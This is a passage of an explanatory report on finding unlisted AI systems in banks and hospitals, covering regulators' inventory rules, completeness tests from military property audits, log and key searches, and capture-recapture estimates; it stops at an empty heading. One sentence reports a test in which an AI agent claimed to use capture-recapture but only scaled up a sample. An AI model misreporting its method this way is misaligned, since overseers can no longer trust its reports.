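The PRA's principles cover British banks and certain investment firms that have permission to calculate capital requirements with their own models. The PRA expects each firm to keep a firm-wide inventory, including models under development and decommissioned ones. Each entry should compare the model's intended use with its actual use, and record its limitations, the date and findings of the last validation, any unfinished repairs and when the next validation is due. Comparing the two uses is particularly valuable because a model can pass validation for one purpose while staff use it for another.

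American guidance is much looser. The Federal Reserve text says only that the inventory should contain enough information to understand the risks of models individually and together. Validation generally comes before first use, but a bank with an urgent need may start earlier if it tells users the model's limitations and considers controls such as limits on use. An inventory should therefore have a separate status for "in use, not yet validated", with the restrictions and a date for finishing validation. Otherwise an emergency exception can last for years without anyone deciding to extend it.

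The two countries also differ on which systems belong on the list. The United States excludes generative AI and agents, but the PRA's *SS1/23* (2023), which introduced the British principles, has no such exclusion. The principles apply regardless of technology, and the British definition of a model allows qualitative inputs and outputs, so it could well include a language model that summarises job applications.

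Neither regulator, in its passage on inventories, asks managers to sign a regular attestation, though a bank can add one. In the United States, the bank decides who vouches for the inventory. The British arrangements come closer to attestation because owners are responsible for their entries, internal auditors check that owners follow the rules, and the PRA (2023) expects firms to update a self-assessment of their whole framework at least once a year.

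British supervisors have still found errors in firms' inventories. In October 2025 the PRA held two meetings with 21 firms, and the slides from its *Model Risk Management AI and ML Roundtable* (2025) describe inventories that contradicted firms' own policies. In the PRA's example, a policy rates every AI model as at least medium complexity, but the inventory lists AI models as low. The slides don't give the number of firms with this problem. Firms use these ratings to decide how thoroughly and how often to validate a model, so an inventory might correctly record that a validation was completed even though it wasn't thorough enough. Comparing the inventory with the policy would reveal this mistake in minutes, but it wouldn't reveal a model that was missing from the inventory.

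### What NIST and ISO ask for

The best-known general frameworks have the same limitation. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework. Its GOVERN 1.6 provision calls for organisations to have ways to inventory AI systems, resourced according to their risk priorities. In the accompanying playbook, NIST suggests naming a person or team to maintain the inventory and deciding which details to record. It prefers an inventory of all systems, or at least the high-risk and high-stakes ones, and warns that a partial inventory may be less valuable than a full one. It also recommends regularly reviewing how complete the inventory of model documentation is, but gives no test for finding what is missing. NIST is revising the framework and will update the playbook afterwards.

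ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, requires an organisation to identify and document the relevant resources for the stages of an AI system's life, according to the text of control A.4.2 reproduced by Aviso Consultancy. NIST compared its framework with the final draft of the standard and matched GOVERN 1.6 to guidance on documenting data, tools, computing equipment and people. A thorough record of these resources would help an assessor examine a known system, but neither the control nor the guidance requires an organisation to search for unknown ones.

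The standard includes internal audits, but the organisation determines the scope of its own management system. The example bank could limit the scope to its personnel department, document every resource behind the application summariser, and pass an audit of those records while leaving the payments agents unlisted. To find the agents, an auditor would have to start outside the inventory, perhaps by listing the accounts that can move money and checking which belong to software.

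## Searching for AI systems that nobody listed

An auditor who lists the accounts that can move money, then checks which of them belong to software, is running what financial auditors call a completeness test. This test starts from what exists and checks that each item is in the inventory. In an existence test, the auditor picks entries from the inventory and checks that each item exists as described. Officials at the US Defense Department (DoD) call the completeness test "floor-to-book" and the existence test "book-to-floor", according to *Defense Real Property* (2020) from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress.

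Existence tests catch harmful errors in an inventory. In Federal News Network's *DoD audit uncovers tens of millions of dollars in unaccounted for spare* (2019), an official in the Defense Department's inspector general's office said that staff won't order a part if the records wrongly show a usable one in stock. In an AI inventory, an entry for a system switched off last year can inflate reported coverage, because its safety case still counts.

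An existence test selects systems from the inventory, so it can't find an unlisted one, however many entries the auditor checks. The hospital group in the earlier example runs 200 in-scope deployments but lists only 80 of them. An auditor could visit all 80, find every one running as described, and still learn nothing about the other 120. Searching the inventory for duplicates, blank fields or mismatched versions improves the 80 entries but doesn't find the missing systems either.

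If the auditor could instead pick 50 of the 200 running deployments at random, about 20 would be on the inventory and 30 would not. But nobody has a list of all the running deployments to pick from. Unlisted items on a military base are easier to find because an auditor can walk around and look for them.

### What auditors found on military bases

Auditors have run both tests on Defense Department property and published the results. The table draws on the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Independent Auditor's Report on the Attestation of the Existence, Completeness, and Rights* (2015) for Army buildings and structures, its *Independent Auditor's Report on the Examination of Existence and Completeness* (2017) for Air Force supplies, and GAO's *DOD Financial Management* (2018) for Navy buildings.

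| Property | Test | Items tested | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Army buildings and structures | Existence | 1,890 | 66 (3.5%) |
| Army buildings and structures | Completeness | 455 | 15 (3.3%) |
| Air Force supplies | Completeness | 1,258 | 57 (4.5%); the quantity on the shelf differed from the record |
| Navy buildings | Existence | 40 | 4 (10%); all demolished |

None of these samples was random, so the percentages can't describe the whole Army, Air Force or Navy. The Air Force failures also include any wrong quantity, which is a milder problem than an item with no record.

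Low error rates in a sample can coexist with very large omissions. After auditors found errors in the Navy's records in 2018, the Navy discovered a warehouse missing from its property records that held about $126 million of aircraft parts. DoD Office of Inspector General's *Understanding the Results of the Audit of the DoD FY 2019 Financial* (2020) adds that within weeks of listing the parts, the Navy could fill more than $20 million of open orders. The Defense Department's comptroller also said that the Air Force had found 478 buildings and structures at 12 bases that were not in its property system (Garamone 2018, for the department's news service).

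For someone searching for AI systems, the reasons for these omissions are more useful than the error rates. GAO's auditors saw a sentry house that the Navy had built around 2006 but had not recorded until 2014. The Navy had paid for it from outside its military construction budget. The officers who kept the property records had no part in approving or funding such projects, so they might never hear of a small one. An inventory team can miss an AI tool in the same way when a department buys it on a company card.

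Sometimes an inventory left out a whole site. The Air Force told auditors that its main system did not include the supplies at Arnold Air Force Base, worth $43.2 million, or at the Air Force Academy, worth $2.6 million. It offered no evidence that the system covered every other base. Checking more shelves at the bases in the system would not have revealed these omissions. An organisation searching for AI systems should therefore first check that its search covers every subsidiary, overseas office and recently acquired company.

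At another base, staff knew about $1.4 million of supplies but left them out of the system because they couldn't tell who owned them. The same can easily happen with an AI tool when the person who built it has left. The inventory team should list the tool anyway, with "owner unknown" as its status, because a dangerous system is worse without an owner.

In February 2019 the Acting Secretary of Defense ordered the armed services to check all their buildings and structures that year, looking both for records without matching property and for property without records. The Navy, Marine Corps and Air Force divided maps of their bases into small segments and sent teams to compare everything they saw in each segment with the records. GAO watched teams at two bases and found that the maps helped them detect unlisted property. The Army relied heavily on earlier inspections and on a mapping system with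 images from as far back as 2017. At Fort Bliss, a single observer checked 58 of about 12,500 assets. Army headquarters had also used the property records to make its lists of assets to verify, so those lists could not include unlisted buildings.

The Navy's auditor later found error rates below 0.5% in both directions for buildings and structures, which suggests that a thorough search can work. But the auditor could not rely on the Navy's results for utilities, some of which are underground. AI systems are more like underground utilities than buildings because they are hard to see.

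*Pentagon fails financial audit for 8th year in a row* (Noury, 2025) reports that the department left a global pool of spare parts for the F-35 fighter out of its 2025 accounts and could not give auditors reliable data on what the pool contained. The department failed its audit again in November 2026, although 14 of its 25 separately audited parts passed (The Straits Times, *Pentagon fails ninth straight audit despite progress in organising finances*, 2026). These organisations have gaps in their records even though they keep most of their property behind fences and armed guards and have been counting it for years.

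### Where AI systems leave traces

A bank's AI systems can't all be found by walking around the bank, so a completeness test has to start from the traces they leave, such as a login or a bill. Each kind of trace reveals only some of the systems. The entries below are based on how each source works, not on measured detection rates.

| Source | Trace | What it misses | False matches |
|---|---|---|---|
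| Network and domain-name logs | A device contacts an AI supplier's website | Phones on mobile data; AI inside other suppliers' products | Someone reading about a product; a web page with a chatbot in the corner |
| Sign-ins and application permissions | An employee opens a tool with a work account, or lets it read work files | Tools that staff open with a personal email address | Tools without AI; permissions that nobody uses |
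| API keys and cloud bills | A program calls a paid model | Free services; models on the bank's own machines; programs that share a key | Finished experiments |
| Purchase and expense records | A payment to an AI supplier | Free tools; AI that comes with an existing contract | Subscriptions that nobody uses |
| Code repositories | Code that loads an AI library or calls a model | Agents built without code; scripts on laptops | Abandoned prototypes; copied examples |
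| Software on devices | AI applications, browser extensions and model files | Tools that run in a web page; personal devices | Assistants that came with the computer and nobody opens |
| Vendor notices | A new AI feature in an existing product | Changes that the vendor doesn't announce | Features that the bank has switched off |
| Staff survey with an amnesty | What people report using | People who distrust the amnesty or don't think of a tool as AI | Several people reporting one system |
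| Workplace visit | What staff do at their desks | Home working, night shifts and rare tasks | Ordinary software that looks like AI |

The source has to be independent of the inventory. If the bank's launch software creates an inventory entry whenever it launches a program, comparing the launch records with the inventory will always give a perfect match, because both record the same launches.

API keys, which let programs call a model, are a good place to begin. Suppose the bank's supplier lists 14 keys that programs have used in the past 90 days, and the inventory accounts for 11. The team asks the developers about the other three. One belongs to a finished test, so a developer cancels it. Another belongs to a listed system that has changed its name. The third belongs to an unlisted agent that updates customers' addresses. This check might take an afternoon. The team should also look at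 how much each of the 11 matched keys is used, since a sudden increase may mean that a second program has started using the same key.

Records of application permissions are nearly as useful. When an employee signs in to an outside tool with a work account, the bank's identity system typically records the person, the tool and what the tool is allowed to do. A note-taking tool that can read every message in the finance director's mailbox is worth asking about, even if it turns out to contain no AI.

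Domain-name logs cover many more people but show much less about each use. Before a browser opens a website, the computer usually looks up the site's numerical address on a domain-name server. The server can log the device, the time and the name of the site, and the bank can compare those names with a list of AI suppliers. The log doesn't include what the employee typed, so a recruiter who asks a chatbot for a recipe leaves the same trace as one who asks it to rank job applicants. Some browsers send encrypted lookups to an outside server, so the bank's log may be incomplete.

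These logs can also overwhelm the team with false matches. If 1,200 devices contacted an AI supplier last month and each takes ten minutes to check, the team needs 200 hours. It should first group the matches by department and supplier, so that it can ask one manager about a whole group, such as why the complaints team suddenly started using a transcription site.

Expense records can reveal purchases too small to go through procurement, such as a £20 monthly subscription that a manager claims as "software". A search of code repositories can look for the names of AI libraries, the addresses of model services and stored prompts. Both searches take little effort to repeat once someone has written them.

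A workplace visit is slow but can reveal a purpose that no log records. The visitor can ask a complaints handler to show how they dealt with their last complaint, from opening it to sending the reply. If a summary appears that the handler didn't write, the visitor can ask where it came from. This is better than asking "Do you use AI?", because someone who relies on an automatic summary may honestly answer no.

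The team has to match each trace to the right inventory entry, whichever source it uses. The Army auditors found that 1,460 of the 2,329 records they reviewed had too little information to identify the asset's location. Some buildings also displayed no number, so an auditor could be at a building and not know whether it was the one in the records. An AI inventory entry that reads "assistant, operations department" creates the same problem. Each entry should also include the system's key identifiers and account names.

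The team should also keep a separate list of what each source found, because the overlap between lists can help estimate how many systems remain unfound.

When the team finds a system, it should estimate when that system was first used. The Navy recorded an abandoned shed as entering service on 16 August 2016, the date its staff found it. If the bank does the same with an AI tool that has been used for two years without a safety case, its records two days later will show only two days of use without one.

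### Weekly searches of federal networks

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which oversees the security of American civilian agencies' networks, already requires those agencies to search for unlisted equipment on a fixed cycle. Its *Binding Operational Directive 23-01* (2022) gave them until 3 April 2023 to start.

| What the agency must do | Interval |
|---|---|
| Search automatically for devices, covering at least all the IPv4 addresses it uses | Every 7 days |
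| Start checking the discovered devices for security weaknesses | Every 14 days |
| Update the data that its scanners use to recognise weaknesses | Within 24 hours of the vendor's latest update |
| Start sending results to a dashboard that it shares with CISA | Within 72 hours of finishing a search |
| Start a special search if CISA asks for one | Within 72 hours, with available results within 7 days |

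An agency can search IPv4 addresses, the older and shorter kind of internet address, by sending a message to each one and seeing what replies. It can also search them by watching network traffic, reading logs or querying the software that runs its cloud services.

Scanning the network is a proper test of completeness because the agency starts from the network rather than its equipment list. It also happens far more often than the annual request for AI inventories, since a scanner should look for an unlisted server within about a week.

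Finding a device rarely reveals whether or how people use AI on it. A scan might find a recruiter's laptop, its operating system and its installed applications, but it won't show that the recruiter is pasting job applications into a chatbot in a browser. If the scan finds a server, it could be running a harmless newsletter assistant or an agent that pays refunds. Someone still has to ask what people use the hardware and software for.

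The directive also excludes software that an outside company manages and provides over the internet, which includes most commercial chatbots. It excludes short-lived computing resources too, such as containers, which are packages of software that can start, do a job and disappear in minutes. These exclusions are reasonable for a directive about network security, but AI often runs in both places, so an agency could meet every deadline and still miss nearly all its AI.

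CISA's requirement that agencies track the search itself, including how often they search and how much of their equipment they cover, is the best idea to borrow. Finding no unlisted AI systems is weak evidence that none exist if the team looked at only one of six cloud accounts. A bank could check keys and application permissions every week, expenses every month and product settings every quarter, and report which departments and accounts each check covered.

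### AI inside approved software, on phones and in employees' own agents

A new AI feature in approved software can be as hard to spot in the logs as in the purchase records, because staff log in as before and their computers contact the same website. If the vendor doesn't announce the change, the best evidence is often the settings on the product's administration page, which show which features are on. Someone responsible for each major product could check that page every quarter and keep new AI features off until the bank has made a scope decision. The team still has to ask staff how they use each feature, because the settings don't show whether an automatic summary saves someone in accounts from reading a long email or helps the fraud team decide which customers to investigate.

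AI use on personal accounts and devices is even harder to find. A bank employee can photograph a customer's letter with a phone, ask a chatbot for a reply over the mobile network, and type the answer into a work computer. The bank's logs would show nothing unusual. Blocking chatbot websites on work computers may even encourage this. The bank has to rely on staff reporting it or managers noticing it, or give staff an approved tool good enough that they stop using their phones.

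Employees can also build agents without writing code, by describing a task to an office software platform and connecting it to their email and files. Such an agent often acts through its maker's account, so the records may show that an employee in payments changed 300 entries when her agent changed them. The platform's administrator can usually export a list of agents, their makers and the systems they connect to. Where no such list exists, the bank can look for accounts that are active at three in the morning or enter data faster than anyone can type. Some matches will be ordinary scheduled software instead.

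Agents that could do serious damage are often easier to find by looking for the access they would need to do it. The bank can list every account that can make a payment, change a customer's details or delete records, and ask each account's owner whether any software uses it. This search doesn't depend on recognising AI, so it will also find old rule-based scripts, some of which may need a review anyway.

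### How common is shadow AI?

Shadow AI is AI that people use for an organisation's work without its approval or knowledge. Surveys can measure part of it, but the result depends heavily on the question. A survey firm might ask the same employees any of these:

- Have you ever used an AI tool at work that your employer didn't provide?
- In the past month, have you used an AI tool for work that your employer hasn't approved?
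- In the past month, have you put customers' personal data into such a tool?

The first question will probably produce the highest figure, because it counts even people who tried a chatbot once with a manager's permission. The second gives reliable answers only if people know what their employer has approved. The third is the closest to measuring harm, but people have the most reason to answer it dishonestly. A company that sells software for detecting shadow AI benefits from a high figure, so its surveys need particular scrutiny. If it counts traffic only at its own customers, its sample includes only organisations that were worried enough to buy the software.

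Even if employees answer a survey honestly, the percentage who use unapproved AI doesn't show how many deployments there are. At a bank with 5,000 employees, 30% would be 1,500 people. They might all be using AI to correct their spelling, which one group entry on the inventory could cover. Or they might include twenty teams that each have a shared set of instructions for deciding which complaints to reject. The survey should ask what the tool does, what data goes into it and whether anyone acts on the output without checking it.

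A bank can get more honest answers with a method that hides each person's answer. It asks 1,000 employees whether they used an unapproved AI tool for work last month, and tells each to toss a coin in private first. Anyone who gets heads answers yes, whatever the truth. Anyone who gets tails answers truthfully. A yes therefore proves nothing about the person who gave it. If *p* is the share who used such a tool, then:

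Expected share of yes answers = ½ + ½*p*

If 620 people answer yes, the estimate of *p* is 2 × 0.62 − 1, or 24%. The coin tosses add uncertainty, so the 95% margin is about six percentage points either way, compared with under three for a direct question with the same result. People also have to trust the coin and follow the instructions. The bank learns only how much shadow AI it has, so it would need the amnesty survey or one of the other sources to find a particular system.

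### Is searching a form of surveillance?

Some of these searches involve monitoring employees, who have good reason to object. Domain-name logs can reveal that someone visited the website of a trade union, a cancer charity or a recruiter. A bank that collects these logs to look for chatbots may later be tempted to use them for other purposes. Also, if staff learn that the bank traces chatbot use to individuals, some will switch to their phones, and the bank will lose its only trace of that use.

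The objection is stronger for some sources than for others. Listing API keys, cloud bills and accounts that can make payments involves very little monitoring of people, because these belong to the bank and exist to run its systems. They are also where the bank is most likely to find agents that can act by themselves. Reading everyone's browsing records is much more intrusive and mostly finds chatbots that can't act on the bank's systems. The bank should therefore search its keys, bills and accounts thoroughly before it considers reading browsing records.

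A chatbot with no access to other systems can still contribute to serious harm. For example, a nurse can ask one to convert a drug dose using only a phone. An organisation relies on people to report uses like this, and monitoring can make them less willing to do so.

An amnesty can help an organisation find unlisted AI systems if its terms are clear. The organisation might promise that nobody who reports a tool within six weeks will be disciplined for having used it without approval. It should state any exceptions in advance, such as stealing data, and explain that it may still have to stop a dangerous use. Managers have to keep the promise. If a nurse gets a formal warning after reporting a chatbot, other staff will probably not report the tools they use.

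If the organisation uses browsing logs, it can reduce the intrusion by counting visits to AI sites by department and deleting the individual records quickly. It could hide the count for any group smaller than, say, 20 people, because counts for small groups can reveal who made the visits. However, a count of 400 visits from the lending department doesn't identify the one employee who is using a chatbot to assess loan applications. Someone has to ask the department, which is slower but gives people a chance to explain.

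People often hide a tool because the official route takes months, and quick approval addresses this. The inventory team could promise to list any reported tool within a day and make a scope decision within a week. Listing a tool must not count as approving it, or people could claim permission to use a dangerous agent just by reporting it. While it decides, the team might allow low-risk uses to continue and pause any tool that can move money or affect a patient's treatment.

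Despite these replies, searching could still drive AI use further out of sight. If visits to chatbot sites fall after the bank announces a search, people may have stopped using them or moved to their phones. The bank can repeat the coin-toss survey to help tell which happened. If visits halve but the survey estimate stays at 24%, people are probably hiding their AI use rather than reducing it.

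## Estimating how many systems remain unfound

A search of the logs gives an organisation a second list of its AI systems to compare with the inventory. If nearly every system found in the logs is already on the inventory, probably few systems are missing from both. If the lists barely overlap, each is missing many systems, and many may be on neither.

Capture-recapture estimates the size of a population from the overlap between two samples. *Estimating Omissions from Searches* (Webster and Kemp, 2012) traces the method to Petersen, who used it in 1896 to estimate how many fish were migrating into a Danish fjord. A biologist catches some fish, marks them and puts them back, and later catches some more. If a quarter of the second catch have marks, the first catch was probably about a quarter of all the fish.

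### Two lists and their overlap

Suppose a bank has 120 AI systems on its inventory, all in scope. A separate search of its logs finds 80 in-scope systems, 48 of which are also on the inventory.

| | In the logs | Not in the logs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the inventory | 48 | 72 | 120 |
| Not on the inventory | 32 | Unknown | Unknown |
| Total | 80 | Unknown | Unknown |

The inventory lists 48 of the 80 systems found in the logs, or 60%. If the log search was as likely to find an unlisted system as a listed one, the inventory should also list about 60% of all the bank's systems. The inventory lists 120 systems, so the bank would have about 120 ÷ 0.6, or 200, in total.

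In symbols, *n*₁ is the number of systems on the inventory, *n*₂ the number in the logs, *m* the number on both and *N* the total:

*m* ÷ *n*₂ ≈ *n*₁ ÷ *N*, so *N* ≈ *n*₁ × *n*₂ ÷ *m* = 120 × 80 ÷ 48 = 200

This formula gives no answer if the lists have nothing in common, and it can be badly wrong if they have only a few systems in common. In 1951 Chapman proposed a correction:

*N* ≈ (*n*₁ + 1)(*n*₂ + 1) ÷ (*m* + 1) − 1 = 121 × 81 ÷ 49 − 1 ≈ 199

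The usual formula for its variance is:

(*n*₁ + 1)(*n*₂ + 1)(*n*₁ − *m*)(*n*₂ − *m*) ÷ [(*m* + 1)²(*m* + 2)] = 121 × 81 × 72 × 32 ÷ (49² × 50) ≈ 188

The square root of 188 is about 13.7, and 1.96 times that is about 27, so the 95% interval runs from about 172 to 226. The bank has found 120 + 80 − 48 = 152 different systems, which leaves about 47 unfound.

If 60 of the bank's systems have a valid safety case, its reported coverage is 50%. Coverage of the systems it has found is 39%, and coverage of the estimated total is about 30%. The 30% is an estimate of true coverage, which could range from 27% to 35% given the interval for the total.

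Webster and Kemp show that Chapman's estimate is often too low. They recommend estimating the number of missing systems as (*n*₁ − *m* + 1)(*n*₂ − *m* + 1) ÷ *m* when both searches look for everything. For the bank this gives about 50 instead of 47, which hardly matters, but the choice of formula matters much more when the overlap is small. In an example they take from epidemiology, two lists of 323 and 101 entries have only three in common. Chapman's formula gives a total of 8,261, and theirs gives 11,014 with a standard deviation of 7,638. A bank whose searches overlap this little should search more before it publishes an estimate.

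### What can make the estimate wrong

The 95% interval allows only for chance in which systems each search found. It is too narrow if the method's assumptions are false. *Hepatitis A surveillance* (Carmona, Vilaró and colleagues, 2018) gives four assumptions: the lists are independent, every case is equally likely to be on a given list, matching records can be identified, and the population does not change during the study. The table shows what happens to the bank's simple estimate when these assumptions fail. The last row adds a group of systems that neither search could find.

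| What happens | Inventory | Logs | On both | Estimate | True total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All the conditions hold | 120 | 80 | 48 | 200 | 200 |
| The log searchers take supplier names from the inventory | 120 | 80 | 64 | 150 | 200 |
| Half the systems are hard for both searches to find | 120 | 80 | 60 | 160 | 200 |
| The team fails to match 8 systems that are on both lists | 120 | 80 | 40 | 240 | 200 |
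| The bank replaces 20 of its systems between the searches | 120 | 80 | 43 | 223 | 200 |
| Another 100 systems run only on personal phones | 120 | 80 | 48 | 200 | 300 |

Two lists are independent if being on one makes a system no more or less likely to be on the other. Log searchers who take supplier names from the inventory will mostly find products the inventory team already knew about. With 64 systems on both lists, the bank would estimate that only 14 remained unfound, when there were really 64. The 95% interval would also shrink to about 139 to 161, so the bank would be more confident in a much worse estimate.

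Disease registers have the same problem. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* points out that the hospital doctors who code diagnoses for one French database are often also responsible for notifying the other sources. Cases on one list are then more likely to be on the other, which makes the estimate too low. Log searchers can cause the opposite error if they skip systems they know are on the inventory, which shrinks the overlap and makes the estimate too high.

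Two teams that work without communicating can still produce too much overlap if some systems are easier for both to find. In the third row of the table, 100 of the systems are purchased products, of which 90 are in the inventory, 60 are in the logs, and 54 are in both. The other 100 are agents built by employees, of which 30 are in the inventory, 20 are in the logs, and 6 are in both. Combining the two groups before estimating gives a total of 160 systems, while estimating each group separately gives the correct figure of 100 for each.

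The hepatitis figures show this effect in real data. Doctors in Catalonia reported 547 cases from 2011 to 2015, laboratories reported 216, and 105 cases were on both lists. Carmona and colleagues estimated a total of 1,121. When they estimated children under 15 and everyone older separately, they got 393 and 959, a total of 1,352, which is about a fifth higher. The bank could likewise estimate purchased products and employee-built agents separately, but splitting the lists makes each overlap smaller, and an overlap of six would leave a very wide interval.

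Matching errors usually push the estimate up. If a system is listed as "complaints assistant" in the inventory but appears only as an account number in the logs, the team may count it as two systems. *Estimating the size of the homeless adolescent population across seven cities* warns of the same error in its Cambodian count, because enumerators may have met some children twice without the records showing a match. The bank has 72 systems only on the inventory and 32 only in the logs. At ten minutes each, someone could check all 104 for missed matches in about 17 hours.

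Launching or retiring systems between the searches also reduces the overlap. If the bank compiled its inventory in January and searched its logs in June, systems it retired in March would be in the inventory but not in the logs. The team should choose one date and remove from both lists any system that was not running on that date.

The 100 systems on personal phones in the last row are a harder problem because they don't change any of the three numbers in the formula. The estimate would be 200 with or without them. The method can only estimate how many systems remain unfound among those the searches had some chance of finding. Webster and Kemp similarly warn that when some items are merely much harder to find, both searchers can miss most of them and think they have been thorough.

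Large official systems are probably more likely than small improvised ones to appear both on the inventory and in the logs. A bank that has checked its matches and dates should therefore treat 200 as a likely minimum. If the matching is poor, the estimate could instead be too high.

### What a third list adds

Nobody can test whether two lists are independent using those lists alone. Carmona and colleagues tried, using a ratio that should be close to one if the lists are independent, and got 0.99. But the ratio depends on the number of cases missing from both lists, which they had estimated by assuming independence. With Chapman's formula, the ratio always equals *m* ÷ (*m* + 1), where *m* is the number of cases on both lists. Here that is 105 ÷ 106, or 0.99, even if the lists are strongly dependent.

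With a third list, the bank can test whether the first two are independent. Suppose it runs an amnesty survey and staff report 50 systems, of which 30 are on the inventory and 20 are in the logs. If the inventory and logs are independent, about 30 × 20 ÷ 50 = 12 of the 50 should be on both. If 18 are on both, the two lists probably also overlap more than independent lists would among the bank's other systems. A statistician can then fit a model that allows for dependence between each pair of lists. The review of French databases strongly recommends using at least three sources for this reason, although only one of the studies it covers did so.

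Adding lists also helps by finding more systems, but the estimate still depends on the choice of model. In *Bayesian estimation of a cancer population by capture-recapture with individual capture heterogeneity*, three sources together listed 787 breast cancer cases. A model that treated all patients as equally easy to find gave a total of about 790, and one that allowed this to vary between patients gave 814. The estimated number of missing cases was therefore about 3 or 27, although the statistical comparison strongly favoured the lower figure.

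Estimates can differ widely even with five sources. *Incidence and Geographical Variation of Amyotrophic Lateral Sclerosis (ALS) in Southern Germany* used five to check a register of a rare nerve disease. The preferred model estimated that 18.9% of cases were missing, while other methods gave estimates from 15.8% to 35.7%. If the bank's estimates differ this much, it should publish the range and explain why it prefers one of them.

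### Searching a random sample of teams

The bank probably has a complete list of its teams, so it can avoid much of the argument about independence by choosing some of them at random and searching each one thoroughly.

Suppose it picks 60 teams and finds no unlisted system in any of them. If a share *p* of all teams had one, the chance of picking 60 teams without one would be (1 − *p*)⁶⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that would make this chance only 5%:

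(1 − *p*)⁶⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 4.9%

The bank can therefore say with 95% confidence that no more than about 5% of its teams have an unlisted system. If it has 400 teams, almost 20 of them could still have one. The bound also doesn't measure how many unlisted systems each of those teams has or how dangerous they are. To bring the bound down to 1%, the bank would have to search 299 teams and find nothing, so looking for rare systems this way takes a lot of work.

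"Thoroughly" means the search would find an unlisted system in any chosen team that had one. If the search would succeed in only 70% of such teams, the bound rises from about 5% to 7%, and at 50% it rises to nearly 10%. The bank could estimate this success rate by asking a few managers to set up harmless unlisted tools and checking how many the searchers find. Planted tools may be easier to find than real ones, so the test will probably overstate the rate.

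*A Design and Analytic Strategy for Monitoring Disease Positivity and Case Characteristics* (2022) sets out similar conditions for testing a random sample of residents for a disease. The test should make no errors, and very few people should refuse it or be impossible to reach. The organisers should wait until voluntary testing has closed before telling people they have been chosen, so that the news doesn't affect who volunteers. The bank should likewise wait until the deadline for inventory entries has passed before naming the chosen teams. It shouldn't assume that a team that refuses the search has no unlisted systems, since that team may have the most to hide.

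If the sample does find unlisted systems, it can serve as the second list in capture-recapture. *Refining capture-recapture methods to estimate case counts in a finite population setting* (2025) explains that the lists are independent by design if one is a simple random sample taken without regard to the other. The other list does not have to be representative at all. For example, the 60 teams might have 30 systems, of which 18 are on the inventory. That is again 60%, so the simple estimate is again 200.

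This estimate is less precise because it relies on fewer systems. Chapman's formula gives a 95% interval of about 147 to 246, almost twice as wide as before. The real uncertainty is greater because systems in the same team tend to resemble each other, so the bank learns less from finding five similar tools in one team than from finding one in each of five teams. But the searchers can ask each team about its phones, so this approach can include systems that would never appear in the logs.

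### How well the method has worked

*Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country* (Gjertsen, Lund and Wergeland, 2022) provides one of the better tests of capture-recapture, using Norwegian registers of deaths from injuries at work between 2000 and 2003. The Labour Inspection Authority had registered 171 deaths and the national register of causes of death had 141, with 98 on both. Together they had 214 different deaths. Capture-recapture gave a total of 246, implying that 32 deaths were on neither register. Two compensation registers then supplied exactly 32 more.

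That impressive result makes the method look slightly better than it was. The final count of 246 includes only deaths that at least one register recorded. The insurers' register covered only about 50% to 60% of the market in high-risk industries, so all four registers may have missed some deaths. A different pair of registers gave an estimate of 265. The Norwegian researchers could match records by an 11-digit personal identification number, whereas a bank may have only a vague system name and an account.

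The correction can be very small if both lists are nearly complete. According to *The completeness of national hip and knee replacement registers*, Norway's joint replacement register included 97% of operations and the hospital register included 94.5%. Capture-recapture lowered the completeness estimate by only 0.2%. Hip replacements are much better documented than chatbots, so most organisations should not expect such a small correction to their AI inventories.

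Results can also be hard to believe. *Data quality in population-based cancer registration* reports an estimated completeness of 59% for a cancer registry in Merseyside and Cheshire, but notes that this figure may reflect flaws in the method as much as gaps in the registry.

Software inspection gives a harsher test, because researchers can use documents with known defects. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) used eight versions of requirements documents that professionals at NASA had inspected, each with 15 to 29 known defects. The table shows the median error in the estimated total for three models.

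| Model | Two inspectors | Three inspectors |
|---|---|---|
| All defects equally easy to find, all inspectors equally good | −36% | −28% |
| Inspectors differ (the simple formula makes this assumption) | −45% | −34% |
| Defects differ | −52% | −28% |

With two inspectors, the second model would typically estimate 11 defects in a document that had 20. Briand and colleagues concluded that no model was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors. For four or more, they recommended a model that allows for some defects being harder to find than others.

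The bank can't correct for this by borrowing an adjustment factor from software inspection. If 199 were 45% too low, the true total would be about 360, but Briand and colleagues tried a similar correction, using the typical error on other documents, and found it unreliable. Estimates that had been far too low generally stayed too low, while those that had been roughly right became too high. *Evaluation of capture recapture models*, another study of requirements documents, found that estimates were too low after one inspection and too high after a second. The bank can still treat these results as a warning about relying on only two lists.

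No published study appears to have used capture-recapture to check an inventory of AI systems. The method's record in health and software shows that it can work, but not how large the error would be for AI systems, which are harder to match and often easier to hide. A bank that tries it should publish the size of each list, the overlap and how it matched the records, so that others can check the estimate, which may be necessary. *Apodex Discovery* (2026) describes a test in which an AI agent had to estimate a number of documents by capture-recapture. The agent named the method in its work but had only scaled up a small sample.

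## How many NHS digital systems in England have a safety case

A hospital in England needs a safety case for almost every digital system it uses in patient care, whether or not the system contains AI. Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues asked the hospitals and local health boards of the National Health Service (NHS) how many of their systems had a safety case, and published the results in October 2025 in *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards*. This is the first national measurement of safety case coverage, and apparently still the only one. It covers digital systems of all kinds and gives no separate figure for AI.

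### One case from the manufacturer and one from the hospital

The duty comes from two Data Coordination Board (DCB) standards issued under the Health and Social Care Act 2012. DCB0129 applies to a system's manufacturer, and DCB0160 to each organisation that uses it. Both standards require a clinical safety officer, a clinician trained in digital safety, to work out how the system could harm patients and what will limit the risk. The resulting argument and evidence form a clinical safety case. An NHS organisation must not buy a system without the manufacturer's case, or start using it without writing its own.

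If ten hospitals buy the same program for prescribing drugs, they can all rely on the manufacturer's DCB0129 case, but each needs its own DCB0160 case. The manufacturer's case might cover a rounding fault that could display ten times the right dose. A hospital's case might cover what nurses do if the network fails at night, or mistakes doctors could make while copying prescriptions from the old system.

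The standards define a health IT system as any product that provides electronic information for health and social care, which includes clerical and purchasing software. Later official guidance mentions only products that affect patients' direct care in real time or close to it, a condition that is not in the original standard. Two hospitals could read these documents in good faith and end up with very different lists of covered systems.

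### What the organisations reported

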